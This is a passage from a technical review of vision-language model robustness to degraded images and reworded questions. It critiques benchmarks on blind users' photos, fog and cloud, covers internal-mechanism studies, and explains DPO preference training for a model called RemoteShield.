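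Choi and colleagues also report that "lack of explicitness" fell from 84.3% to 69.7% of imperfect answers, and take this as direct confirmation that rewriting removes ambiguity. But the label marks answers that miss facts on the checklist, not questions that are ambiguous, so its decline is nearly the same result as the rise in scores.

Choi and colleagues do not report running the explicit questions without pictures, a test that would help settle the matter. If GPT-5 still scored 50%, most of its 57.6% would be due to text that someone else had extracted from the picture. If it scored 20%, the model would still depend heavily on its own reading of the image. A rewrite that states the user's aim but adds no visual details would be another useful control.

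The comparison with web search has a related flaw. GPT-5 gains 7.6 points from searching and 9.6 from the rewritten question, and Choi and colleagues infer that search can't make up for a vague question. But GPT-5.1 used web search to confirm names while rewriting, and the human checkers searched too, so the explicit question already contains search results even in the "without search" condition. The gap is also only 2 points on 653 questions, and the published standard errors cover repeated runs, not the choice of questions. It is still plausible that a question such as "How do I do this?" gives a text search engine no useful terms to search for.

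The published gains of 8 to 22 points were measured on unusually hard questions, which limits how far they generalize. The difficulty filter kept about one question in eight, because older models had answered the rest well in their original wording. If rewriting gained 9.6 points on the questions kept at that step and nothing on those removed, the average gain over all of them would be 1.2 points, though the true figure is unknown. The posts were also written for other people on a forum, and users may write differently to a chatbot.

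Gains were smaller in a pilot with 100 English questions from Stack Exchange. GPT-5 rose from 60.8% to 65.6%, and GPT-5 Nano from 44.4% to 47.6%, a gain of 3.2 points compared with 21.7 on the Korean questions. Choi and colleagues attribute the difference to Korean cultural knowledge, which 23.7% of the Korean questions require. The difficulty filter probably contributed too. It removed 88% of the Korean questions that reached it but only 5% of the English ones, so the English set contains many more questions that models could already handle.

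### Colloquial questions and underspecified ones

A colloquial question is informal but complete. For example, "Ok so the planes on the apron there, how many we got" means the same as "How many planes are on the apron?" An underspecified question leaves out information needed to answer it, which the image may or may not supply. The examples in the table are invented.

| Question | Picture | Best response |
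|---|---|---|
| ok so the planes on the apron there, how many we got | Seven aircraft and twelve trucks | 7 |
| how many? | Seven aircraft on an otherwise empty apron | 7 |
| how many? | Seven aircraft and twelve trucks | Both counts, or a question back |

The assumption behind a matched pair, that both versions have the same correct answer, holds only for the first two rows. In the third row, the explicit question might be "How many aircraft are on the apron?", with the answer 7. A model given only "how many?" can't know that the question is about aircraft. If half the users who write this mean the aircraft and half mean the trucks, no single number can be right more than half the time.

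Scoring by agreement would still reward "7" and penalize a model that gives both counts or asks which the user means. Training on such a pair would teach the model to guess confidently. Shorthand questions such as "small ac count" are nearly this ambiguous.

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Ask* (Jian, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4 to make clear questions with known answers ambiguous, so the intended question is always known. In some of the new questions it is unclear which object is meant, in some it is unclear what the user wants to know, and some contain a misspelled or substituted name.

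LLaVA-1.5-13B scored 36.3% on the misspellings, 31.7% on the unclear references and 29.4% on the unclear intentions. The groups contain different questions, so the comparison is loose, but the order makes sense. A picture of a terrier usually shows what "terier" means, but not whether the user wants to know the dog's breed or its age.

Jian and colleagues also measured how often models asked for clarification. GPT-4o asked on 44% of the ambiguous questions and answered the rest directly, though training can change this behavior. The ambiguity in this test is artificial, so the results show how models respond to missing information but not how often real users leave it out.

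### Photographs taken by blind people

The largest body of evidence on naturally poor photographs comes from VizWiz, a phone app through which blind people sent pictures, usually with a question, to remote helpers. For *Assessing Image Quality Issues for Real-World Problems*, Chiu, Zhao and Gurari (2020) had five crowdworkers label the quality of each of 39,181 VizWiz photographs, and counted a label if at least two workers chose it.

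By this rule, 55.6% of the photographs were badly framed, 41.0% were blurred and 17.5% needed rotating. Poor lighting and obstructions were much rarer. Chiu and colleagues report that 51.6% had at least one flaw, which is lower than the 55.6% with bad framing. The voting rule probably explains this, because if three workers report bad framing and two report no flaws, the photograph gets both labels. It is fair to say that about half the photographs were flawed, but the exact share depends on the rule.

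These frequencies differ from those in synthetic benchmarks, where many of the flaws are fog, noise and compression. Bad framing, the most common flaw in real photographs, has only rough equivalents there, such as masks over part of the picture. In 14.8% of all VizWiz photographs, at least two of the five workers couldn't recognize the content, so an accurate answer may not be possible. Most of these photographs were also labelled as blurred or badly framed.

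Garg, Morgan and colleagues (2025), in *It's trained by non-disabled people*, tested how well more recent models identify household products in VizWiz photographs. In a survey of 86 blind and low-vision people who already used AI tools to describe images, 77% used them for products at least weekly. Researchers graded all 7,436 captions by hand, counting a caption as correct only if it got the product, brand and variety right. The table gives the percentage of correct captions.

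| Photographs | Number | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.2 90B | Molmo 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flaws | 729 | 98.5 | 95.7 | 86.1 | 86.8 |
| Any flaw | 1,130 | 74.9 | 71.7 | 44.1 | 36.1 |
| Blur only | 143 | 78.3 | 79.0 | 49.7 | 51.7 |
| Bad framing only | 250 | 83.6 | 76.4 | 55.6 | 49.6 |
| Rotation only | 55 | 89.1 | 87.3 | 70.9 | 34.5 |
| Blur and bad framing | 242 | 71.1 | 67.8 | 36.4 | 35.5 |
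| Blur and rotation | 75 | 57.3 | 66.7 | 36.0 | 18.7 |

The two closed models lose about a quarter of their correct captions on flawed photographs, and the two open models lose about half or more. Rotation lowers Molmo's accuracy from 86.8% to 34.5%, although rotating the whole image did little harm in the synthetic benchmarks. The task may explain the difference, because a model must read small print on a package to name the product's variety, while a multiple-choice question often requires only the general content of the image.

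The flaws may not explain the whole loss, because the flawed and flawless photographs show different products. A small, curved bottle might be harder for a person to photograph and also harder for a model to identify, even in a perfect picture. Garg and colleagues use a regression to adjust for rounded labels and large panels of text, but it can't adjust for unrecorded properties. *Explaining CLIP's performance disparities on data from blind/low vision users* (2023) uses a similar statistical approach to study an older image-and-text model.

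The selection of photographs also affects the result, since it can increase or reduce the measured effect of flaws. Garg and colleagues removed even mildly imperfect pictures from the flawless group and required at least four of five workers to report a flaw in each picture in the other group, which makes the difference between the groups larger. They also left out pictures that most workers couldn't caption, so the models weren't tested on the worst ones.

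Two photographs of the same type of medicine box, Mucinex, come close to a controlled test. Both are blurred and rotated by 90 degrees. In one, the edge of the picture cuts off half of the "M", and all four models fail. In the other, the whole letter is visible, and three of the four succeed. More pairs like this, such as successive attempts to photograph one object, would help researchers separate the effect of the flaw from that of the product while still using real photographs.

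Flaws also often occur together in real photographs. In this test, 59% of the flawed pictures had more than one. Blur alone lowers GPT-4.1's score by 20.2 points and bad framing alone by 14.9, but the two together lower it by 27.4, which is less than the sum. Blur and rotation together lower it by 41.2 points, which is more than the 29.6-point sum of their separate drops. These figures again compare different products, and the blur and rotation result rests on only 75 photographs, so they mainly suggest that no single rule for adding up losses will work.

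The wrong answers were often specific. When a photograph cut off the name on a box of Sprite Zero, GPT-4.1 called it Dr Pepper and the other three models called it Pepsi. Gemini 2.5 Flash described a blurred can of kidney beans as sliced strawberries in syrup. The prompt discouraged vague language, which may have encouraged such guesses. A blind user has no easy way to notice these errors.

### Driving in real fog

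*ObsDriveBench* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on recordings of real drives in different weather. Each example includes a camera image and top-down pictures made from radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. In one task, models must say whether a given sensor shows an object fully, partly or not at all. The table gives some of the scores, in percent.

| Model | Normal weather | Fog | Sleet |
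|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39.6 | 37.8 | 53.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.2 | 57.4 | 49.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 41.6 | 34.8 | 42.2 |
| Dolphins (a driving model) | 50.7 | 39.6 | 28.4 |

Yan and colleagues describe a consistent loss of performance, but fog hardly changes the scores of GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and GPT-5 does much better in sleet than in normal weather. The scenes differ between weather conditions, and so do the correct answers, because fog makes visible objects only partly visible. If "partly" is correct for 40% of objects in clear weather and 60% in fog, a model that always answers "partly" will score 20 points higher in fog. The task therefore measures how well a model judges visibility, which is useful but different from robustness.

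Gemini 3.1 Pro refined the benchmark's labels and questions before humans checked them, so the benchmark may favour that model's answers. Two models also have identical scores in all five kinds of weather, which is almost certainly a copying error, since their scores by sensor are very different.

Du, Yuan and colleagues (2026) collected 7,465 pairs of real foggy images and descriptions for *WeatherReasonSeg*, and asked models to outline the object each description refers to. They report that models which reason about the description reach only half the accuracy of the best perception-based methods. This result compares methods only in bad weather, so it doesn't show how much fog itself reduces accuracy.

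*Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* (2026) uses artificial fog instead of real fog so that it can compare each clear scene with a foggy version of the same scene. It also asks every question with and without the image. No test of real fog described here has both controls.

### Real cloud in satellite images

No published test seems to compare a multimodal language model's answers to ordinary questions about the ground under real cloud and under a clear sky. *On the Capabilities and Limitations of Zero-Shot Open-Vocabulary Cloud Segmentation* (2026) uses real clouds from six satellite datasets, but the task is to outline the clouds.

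The closest evidence comes from models that only label land cover, such as forest or farmland. *CBEN* (Stricker, Iwamura and Kise, 2026) tested several that combine optical and radar images and were trained on clear scenes. When the optical images contained real cloud, the models' average precision, a measure of how well they rank correct labels above wrong ones, fell by 23 to 33 percentage points. Radar passes through cloud, so the models still had useful information about the ground. Training on cloudy images raised scores on such images by 17 to 29 points, which suggests that much of the loss came from unfamiliarity with cloud rather than missing information.

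These drops are far larger than GeoChat's loss of 0.6 points in scene classification under simulated cloud. The models, tasks and amounts of cloud all differ, so the gap doesn't show that simulations are too gentle. Stricker and colleagues do give reasons to distrust simulations. Artificial clouds made from random noise don't follow the patterns of real ones. Real clouds can also mislead a model as well as hide things, because cloud resembles snow and its shadow resembles water or burned land.

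Clouds cover about 55% of the Earth's land at any moment, yet most datasets exclude cloudy images, partly because people can't label what the clouds hide. Stricker and colleagues could use labels from clear days because land cover changes slowly. That doesn't work for counting aircraft on an apron, since some will have left before the satellite's next clear view. Testing that question with real clouds would require a separate record of which aircraft were there when the satellite passed.

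## What changes inside the model when the input is degraded

Researchers have proposed three main explanations for why degraded images lead to wrong answers. The encoder's vectors for different images may become too similar, fine detail may disappear when the encoder divides the image into patches, or the language model may ignore the unclear image and give the answer that is usually true. Much of the evidence is correlational, meaning that some quantity inside the model changes as accuracy falls. Stronger evidence comes from interventions, in which researchers replace an internal vector, leave the rest of the model unchanged, and check whether the answer changes.

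### Image vectors become more alike

CLIP, the image-and-text model that MMCBench uses to score captions, can also classify a photograph by finding the class description whose vector is closest to the photograph's. Bao, Deng and He (2025), in *Mint*, measured how degradation affects CLIP's image vectors. They compared two kinds of spread:

- Between-class variance is the average squared distance from each class's mean vector to the overall mean.
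- Within-class variance is the average squared distance from each image's vector to the mean of its class.

Bao and colleagues tested small photographs from 100 classes under 15 types of degradation, each at five severities. As severity rose, the variance of the model's image representations shrank both within and between classes, which they call variance collapse. Across the 75 degraded conditions and the clean one, between-class variance had a correlation of 0.98 with accuracy.

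To explain the collapse, they model each image vector as four parts: the class signal, other content such as the background, a shift that the degradation adds to every image, and noise that differs between images. CLIP rescales all vectors to the same length, so anything the degradation adds leaves less room for the class signal. If M, B, D and N are the squared lengths of the four parts and s is the severity:

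between-class variance = M / (M + B + s²D + s²N)

within-class variance = (B + s²N) / (M + B + s²D + s²N)

The table uses invented values (M = 4, B = 4, D = 8, N = 4).

| Severity | Between classes | Within classes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.36 | 0.2 |

Without the noise, the ratio would stay at 1.0, because all distances would shrink together and the classes would remain as distinct as before. So bunching doesn't have to cause errors by itself, but a shared shift can still cause them by moving every image closer to the same class description.

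Bao and colleagues also tried to reverse the collapse by adjusting the encoder during use to push the predicted classes apart. At the highest severity, this raised accuracy on the 100 classes from 35.8% to 44.1%. Between-class variance also rose in the conditions they examined. But the method also moves the text vectors towards the images, so the gain may not come from the higher variance alone.

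These results come from CLIP used as a classifier, with one vector per image. A multimodal model passes many patch vectors to its language model, so the effect on answers may differ. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) compared several stages of multimodal models under noise, blur and snow, and found that the damage to the image vectors didn't fully carry through to the answers. The paper links this to the generally poor transfer of visual information to the answers.

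### Putting the clean vectors back

In *Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models*, Bhutani, Gupta and colleagues (2026) selected questions that a model answered correctly with a clean photograph but wrongly with a blurred, noisy or darkened version. They then ran the model on the degraded version, replaced the vectors of some image tokens with those from the clean run, and ran the remaining layers.

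Replacing every image vector with its clean counterpart as it enters the language model shows little, because this almost exactly recreates the clean run. Counting how many vectors need replacing is more informative. In four models with image encoders, replacing the 12 to 23 most influential vectors repaired half as many answers as replacing all of them. Replacing vectors in random order took four to fifteen times as many to repair the same number of answers. Many errors therefore seem to depend on damage to a small part of the picture. Finding the influential vectors required the clean photograph, so the method is useful for studying errors but not for repairing them in practice.

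Restoring image vectors also stops working beyond a certain depth, because information has by then moved from the image positions to the positions of the question's words. Bhutani and colleagues set the limit at the layer where restoration has half the effect it has at the input. For example, if restoration repairs 100 answers at the input, 60 at layer 10 and 40 at layer 12, the limit is layer 11. The limit differed between models, but for a given model it was similar for blur, noise and darkness, with a spread of at most 1.44 layers on MMBench. The three degradations may therefore disrupt the same route through the model.

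Bhutani and colleagues also trained probes, simple classifiers that predict the answer from the model's internal vectors. The probes still worked in layers where restoring the image vectors no longer changed the answer. A successful probe alone therefore doesn't show that the information in a layer affects the output.

### Fine detail and the patch stage

Blur can erase a detail such as a thin wing before the image reaches the encoder, or the encoder can fail to pass on a wing that is still faintly visible. To distinguish these cases for noise, Bhutani and colleagues cleaned noisy photographs with Restormer, an image-restoration network that doesn't use the clean original. Of the answers lost to noise that vectors from the clean image could repair, this recovered 57% for LLaVA-1.5 and 70% for Qwen2-VL.

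The noisy pixels therefore probably still held enough information in many cases, and the models failed to use it. But Restormer was trained on other photographs, so some of the restored detail may be a good guess based on them. The check covered only noise, and blur may leave less information to recover.

Erol (2026), in *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, tested whether a small model with a fixed-resolution encoder is especially sensitive to blur. Erol mainly compared SmolVLM2-500M, which is small enough for phones, with the larger Qwen2.5-VL-7B, compressed to 4 bits per weight. Erol blurred 100 images that both models had handled correctly, then added two uncompressed Qwen models to the comparison.

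| Model | Bits per weight | Clean | Blurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLM2-500M | 16 | 100% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 16 | 81% | 77% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 16 | 97% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 4 | 100% | 97% |

The two main models lost the same amount, with a 95% interval of 0 to 7 points for each. Erol takes the other rows as a sign that compression increases sensitivity to blur and larger size reduces it. But the selection guaranteed that SmolVLM2 and the compressed Qwen started at 100%, so their scores could only fall, while the uncompressed 7B model's score could also rise. The compressed and uncompressed versions both ended at 97%.

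The results also don't support the idea that SmolVLM2's encoder is a bottleneck, because SmolVLM2 lost three images and Qwen2.5-VL-3B lost four. But a difference of one image is too small to rule the idea out.

### Falling back on what is usually true

Models can answer many questions without the image, so they might also answer without using it when it is unclear. Researchers could test this for fog by checking whether the wrong answers it introduces match those the model gives with no image.

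Erol's study offers only indirect evidence. GPT-4o sorted the models' wrong answers to everyday visual questions by type of error. Of the errors it placed in the three main types, it labelled 20.4% of the compressed Qwen's and 4.2% of SmolVLM2's as "prior bias", meaning a plausible answer that ignores the image. But the photographs were clean and GPT-4o saw only the text, so these labels can't show what blur does.

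Other researchers alter a model's internal vectors when a sharp image conflicts with general knowledge. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) ran models on pictures such as a blue banana and replaced the vectors at one layer with those from a picture of a yellow banana. This changed 60% to 84% of answers from the visible colour to the usual one. But the replacement vectors came from a picture that showed yellow, so the change may reflect that picture rather than the model's prior knowledge.

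*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) keeps the image fixed and uses two prompts, one asking for an answer based on the picture and the other for an answer based on general knowledge. It then swaps single model components between the two runs. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) adds noise to the visual tokens inside the model until accuracy falls to chance, then restores one component at a time. Neither study adds fog or blur to the picture itself, so they don't test whether ordinary degradation makes a model rely more on prior knowledge.

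Prior knowledge might also help a model answer correctly despite a degraded image. *Corrupted but Correct* (2026) examined images deliberately altered to mislead a model. The encoder's vectors changed by a similar amount whether or not the attack succeeded, but successful and failed attacks diverged around layers 15 to 18 of the 28-layer language model. The paper concludes that the language model determines the outcome, perhaps by using general knowledge to correct the damage.

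One of its own results weakens this conclusion. A probe on the connector's output separated successful attacks from failed ones with a score of 0.858, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The two groups therefore already differed before the language model processed them. The evidence also comes from reading internal vectors, not changing them.

### Less support for right answers, more luck for wrong ones

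*Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (Sui, Li and colleagues, 2025) measures how much support a model gives each option in a multiple-choice question. These measurements provide evidence on whether a poor image leaves the model with only its prior knowledge, which would make its errors systematic, or makes its choices more random, which would turn some wrong answers into right ones by luck.

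Uncertainty and mismatch are both calculated from the model's scores for the options, after converting the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Uncertainty is the entropy of these probabilities, scaled from 0 (all on one option) to 1 (evenly spread). Mismatch compares confidence with correctness. It is 1 minus the top probability if the answer is right, and the top probability if the answer is wrong.

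In this invented example, A is correct.

| Image | A | B | C | D | Uncertainty | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.51 | 0.20 |
| Blurred | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.60 |

The model answers A both times, so accuracy stays the same, but support for A halves. Sui and colleagues' overall score is the reduction in mismatch, with penalties when a model becomes more certain as mismatch rises or less certain as it falls. Here mismatch rises by 0.40 and no penalty applies, so the score is −0.40.

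Mismatch can be lower when two answers are nearly tied, even if the model picks the wrong one. If A had 0.35 under blur and B had 0.40, the answer would be wrong, but mismatch would be only 0.40 instead of 0.60. The overall score for a whole model also adds little information beyond accuracy, since it is within 0.018 of the change in accuracy for all 13 models tested.

Changes between right and wrong answers are more informative. Sui and colleagues applied 19 degradations at five severities to 849 questions. Answers went from right to wrong in 12.04% of comparisons and from wrong to right in 4.82%, a net loss of 7.2 points. As severity rose, the score became more negative for questions the models had first answered correctly and more positive for those they had first answered wrongly.

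Random guessing alone could produce this pattern. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 four-option questions right, and degradation turns the same proportion of its right and wrong answers into guesses.

| Share guessed | Right answers lost | Wrong answers corrected | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| 20% | 9 | 2 | 53 |
| 40% | 18 | 4 | 46 |

In the last row, 18 correct answers became wrong and 4 wrong answers became correct, but overall accuracy shows only the net loss of 14. More wrong answers become correct as degradation gets stronger, even though the image never becomes more useful.

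In the real data, the models lost 23.2% of their right answers and corrected 10.0% of their wrong ones. With four options per question, a model that guessed at random on about 31% of questions would lose the same share of its right answers and correct 7.7% of its wrong ones. Guessing could therefore explain most of the apparent improvement, though real models don't guess evenly among the options. Sui and colleagues also attribute the improvement to instability rather than better use of the image.

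These rates are probably higher than for ordinary questions, because Sui and colleagues kept only questions on which degradation made three small models change their answers. Blur did the most damage to previously correct answers, which they take as a hint that fine detail is a bottleneck. They acknowledge that they can't prove an internal mechanism from option probabilities.

### How rewording reaches the answer

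In a common layout, the image tokens come before the question, and each position can use information only from earlier positions. Rewording the question therefore changes only the vectors from the question onwards, leaving the image tokens' vectors the same in every layer of the language model.

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, analysed how such a change affects the output of text-only models with up to 4 billion parameters. Let Δh be the difference between a model's internal vectors for two wordings, and let g be the gradient, which describes how the log-probability of the correct answer responds to small movements of the vector. For a small difference:

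change in log-probability ≈ g · Δh

The size of this change can't exceed the length of g times the length of Δh:

|change in log-probability| ≤ ‖g‖ × ‖Δh‖

If the lengths are 0.05 and 20, the limit is 1, so the probability can change by a factor of at most about 2.7. It may not change at all if Δh is at right angles to g, so a high limit doesn't mean that the change will be large. The formula is also only an approximation when Δh is large, as it was in Llama-3.2-3B, where its length grew from near 0 in the early layers to about 70.

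Liu and Chu compared edits by the length of Δh, because a longer Δh raises the limit. In most tests, typing errors moved the vectors furthest, followed by formatting slips such as extra spaces, and then by synonyms. Liu and Chu suggest that typos most disrupt how words are split into tokens. Their main text and appendix give opposite results on whether replacing tokens or shifting their positions has more effect.

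A large internal change doesn't necessarily mean a large loss of accuracy. In Promptception, the test of 61 prompts described earlier, misspelling the instruction barely affected multimodal models. However, those models were mostly larger, and the questions had no typos.

Liu and Chu also copied the internal state for one wording into the run for another. In Qwen1.5-4B, the average gap in log-probability fell from 2.49 to 1.66 when they did this a quarter of the way through the layers, and to 0.73 at three-quarters. This shows that the internal state carries the effect of wording, as expected, since any effect on the output has to pass through that state. The result doesn't explain why the two wordings produced different states.

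The inequality also applies to a multimodal model if the image stays fixed, but the measured distances and the ranking of edits may differ. In such a model, the question's vectors also depend on information from the image, which a text-only test can't measure. Repeating the copying experiment with one photograph and two wordings would show how much of the effect carries over.

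## How preference learning over clean and perturbed inputs works

Copying in vectors from the clean photograph can repair an answer only when that photograph is available, so in practice the model has to learn beforehand to handle a foggy one. The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to reproduce correct answers to perturbed inputs. Preference learning adds a worse answer to each example, so the model also learns what to avoid.

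### A preferred answer, a rejected answer and a frozen copy

In direct preference optimization (DPO), each training example consists of an input, a preferred answer and a rejected answer. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method to simplify a longer procedure. In that procedure, people compared pairs of answers, and a separate reward model learned to predict their choices. Reinforcement learning then trained the language model to earn high predicted rewards. DPO trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

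Before training starts, the researchers freeze a copy of the model, called the reference model. For each answer, DPO compares the probability under the model in training with the probability under the frozen copy:

log-ratio = log (probability under the model in training / probability under the reference model)

gap = log-ratio of the preferred answer − log-ratio of the rejected answer

loss = −log σ(β × gap), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

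The two copies start out identical, so the gap is 0 and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.693. Min and colleagues set β to 0.1, so a gap of 8 lowers the loss to −log σ(0.8), or 0.371.

Suppose the correct count is 7, and the reference model gives "7" a probability of 0.30 and "6" a probability of 0.50. If training triples the probability of "7" to 0.90 and divides that of "6" by 1,000 to 0.0005, the odds of "7" against "6" grow 3,000-fold. The gap is the natural logarithm of 3,000, or about 8.0.

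If two longer answers open with the same words, such as "There are", those words contribute equally to both log-ratios and cancel, so only the tokens from the first difference onwards affect the loss. SFT instead trains on every token of the correct answer.

### Where the formula comes from

Rafailov and colleagues start from the goal of the older procedure, which is to maximize

average reward − β × distance from the reference model

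The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average log-ratio over the answers that the model itself produces. For any reward r, the model that best meets this goal is

p(answer | input) = p_ref(answer | input) × exp(r / β) / Z(input)

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Computing it would mean summing over every possible answer, which is impractical. But the equation can be solved for the reward:

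r = β × log-ratio + β × log Z(input)

The last part of the derivation uses the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the probability of preferring one answer to another is σ of the difference between the answers' rewards. Z depends only on the input, so it cancels when both answers belong to the same input. This leaves σ(β × gap), and the DPO loss is its negative logarithm. According to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), the log-ratios still include the penalty for moving away from the reference model.

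### What beta controls

A larger beta keeps the model closer to the reference model. If one answer's reward is 1 higher than another's, the best model multiplies the reference model's odds of giving the higher-reward answer over the other by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, when beta is 0.1, but by only e², or about 7, when beta is 0.5.

The same effect appears during training. Each update raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, weighted by σ(−β × gap). The loss and this weight both shrink as the gap grows, as shown in the table.

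| Gap | Loss, β = 0.1 | Weight, β = 0.1 | Loss, β = 0.5 | Weight, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.598 | 0.45 | 0.313 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 0.371 | 0.31 | 0.018 | 0.02 |
| 20 | 0.127 | 0.12 | 0.000 | 0.00 |

Once an example's gap reaches 8, it has almost no further influence if beta is 0.5. If beta is 0.1, it still has more than half of its initial weight and continues to pull the model away from the reference. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could cause the model to degenerate.

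### How RemoteShield builds its pairs

Nobody states a preference in the training of RemoteShield, the model that Min and colleagues built from Qwen3-VL-8B. A program scores the model's own answers and picks the pair:

1. Build the condition set, whose four versions share one reference answer.
2. Sample N answers to each version from the untrained model.
3. Score all 4N answers against the reference answer.
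4. Take the highest-scoring answer in the whole pool as preferred and the lowest-scoring one as rejected.
5. Attach this one pair to the clean input and to the fully perturbed input, which gives two training examples.

The main text gives no value for N. The table shows an invented example with two answers per version and ten aircraft in the image.

| Version | Sampled answers | Scores |
|---|---|---|
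| Clean | 10, 9 | 1, 0.74 |
| Image degraded | 9, 8 | 0.74, 0.55 |
| Question reworded | 10, 9 | 1, 0.74 |
| Both | 8, 4 | 0.55, 0 |

The preferred answer is 10 and the rejected one is 4. The model trains on this pair twice, once with the sharp image and the original question, and once with the foggy image and the reworded question. The roughly 20,000 training tasks therefore yield up to 40,000 examples, half of them clean. The versions with only fog or only rewording add answers to the pool, but the model never trains on them as inputs.

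The selection rule depends only on the scores, so it is broader than the aim Min and colleagues describe, which is to favour stable answers over failures caused by perturbation. If the model had answered 4 to the clean input and 10 in fog, the training pair would have been the same. Some rejected answers are therefore ordinary mistakes unrelated to fog or wording.

The reference answer never enters the pool, so the model can only learn to prefer an answer it already produces some of the time. Pooling answers from four conditions makes it more likely that the pool contains a right one. If each sampled answer has a 10% chance of being right, four answers include a right one 34% of the time and sixteen include one 81% of the time. Sampling from the model also means the reference model assigns reasonably high probability to both answers for at least one version of the task. Rafailov and colleagues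 recommend this kind of match between the reference model and the training answers.

Min and colleagues train for eight passes over the data with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds small trainable matrices to the network and leaves the original weights unchanged. They apply it to "all linear layers", but this may not include the image encoder. They use the Swift software framework, and according to Swift's *Command Line Parameters*, its "all-linear" setting adds the matrices only to the language model by default when the model is multimodal. If they kept that default, the image encoder didn't change, and any performance gain in fog must come from the language model making better use of the same image vectors.

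### Three scoring rules

For scene labels, yes/no questions and other short answers, the score is 1 if the answer matches the reference after standard text clean-up, and 0 otherwise.

Counts earn partial credit. If the predicted count is p and the correct one is g:

score = exp(−3 × |p − g| / g), or 0 if the error is more than half of g

With ten aircraft, the scores are:

| Answer | Relative error | Score |
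|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 1 |
| 9 | 10% | e^(−0.3) = 0.74 |
| 8 | 20% | e^(−0.6) = 0.55 |
| 5 | 50% | e^(−1.5) = 0.22 |
| 4 | 60% | 0 |

Under exact matching, 9 and 4 would both score 0, so a near miss would be scored the same as a large error. Wrong answers get no partial credit when the true count is very small. If there is one aircraft, an answer of 2 is off by 100% and scores 0. If there are none, every wrong count scores 0.

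For visual grounding, the program pairs predicted boxes with reference boxes by Hungarian matching, as in CCA, then calculates

score = sum of the IoUs of the paired boxes / number of reference boxes

The formula lowers the score for missing boxes but not for extra ones. If the reference has two boxes and the model draws only one of them, perfectly, the score is 0.5. But if someone asks for only the tennis court on the left and the model draws a separate box around each of the two courts, the answer can still score the full 1. It could then become the preferred answer, although it ignores part of the request.

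### When all the answers score alike

Many pools will contain no useful contrast. If every answer to a scene question is "airport" and that is correct, the preferred and rejected answers are the same text. Their log-ratios are always equal, so the gap stays at 0 and the DPO loss stays at 0.693 however the model changes, and the example provides no training signal.

A pool of different wrong answers is more of a problem. If the correct label is "airport" and the model answers only "stadium" and "school", all the answers score 0. Choosing the highest- and lowest-scoring answers then doesn't determine which is preferred and which is rejected, and the main text doesn't specify how to handle ties. One program might select the same answer twice, while another might train the model to prefer "stadium" to "school". The obvious remedy is to drop such pools.

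Scores for boxes rarely tie, but they can be very close. DPO uses only the order of the two answers, so boxes with scores of 0.62 and 0.60 form a pair with the same initial weight as boxes with scores of 0.95 and 0. The preferred answer can also be poor. If the best box in a pool has an IoU of 0.2, it becomes the preferred answer even though it would count as wrong in the test. Requiring a minimum score for the preferred answer, or a minimum difference between the two scores, would remove these cases but leave less training data.

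### Where consistency comes from

RemoteShield's loss contains no term that compares the model's answers under the two conditions. Apart from averaging over tasks, it is just

loss = DPO loss on the clean input + DPO loss on the fully perturbed input

Both parts of the loss use the same preferred answer and the same rejected answer. Training pushes the model towards the preferred answer, 10, on the clean input and, separately, on the foggy, reworded one. If both succeed, the model's two answers agree. A reward for agreement alone would also favour a model that answers 4 both times, but this loss stays high for that model.

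A model can have a low DPO loss on both clean and perturbed inputs and still be more confident on the clean ones. DPO measures the gap between the preferred and rejected answers relative to the reference model's gap on the same input, so the model keeps any extra confidence it started with on clean images. For example, if the reference odds of "10" against "4" are 12 to 1 on the clean input and even on the perturbed one, multiplying both odds by the same factor gives equal losses but leaves the clean odds 12 times as high.

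| Gap reached in both conditions | Clean odds | Perturbed odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| 1 | 33 to 1 | 2.7 to 1 |
| 8 | 36,000 to 1 | 3,000 to 1 |

The clean odds remain 12 times as high as the perturbed odds throughout training. The answers become consistent because "10" eventually beats "4" by a wide margin in both conditions, not because the two sets of probabilities become equal. The loss starts at 0.693 for both inputs, even if the model already answers the clean one correctly, so it initially gives no extra weight to the condition in which the model is weaker.

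The loss does not directly cover fog alone or rewording alone. A model that handles inputs with neither change and inputs with both will probably generalize to these cases, but only a test can confirm that.

### An extra term for the preferred answer

The loss that Min and colleagues print is standard DPO, but their list of settings includes rpo_alpha = 0.1. In Swift, this setting changes the loss to

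loss = DPO loss + rpo_alpha × SFT loss

The SFT loss is the negative log-probability of the preferred answer. According to Swift's *RLHF* page, mixing in some of this loss makes training more stable. The term is off by default. The documentation lists 1 as the weight recommended in the original paper, while Min and colleagues use 0.1.

It is added because DPO depends only on the gap between the preferred and rejected answers' probabilities. The preferred answer can therefore become less probable if the rejected answer falls faster. The table shows two different ways that training can multiply the odds of "7" against "6" by 3,000.

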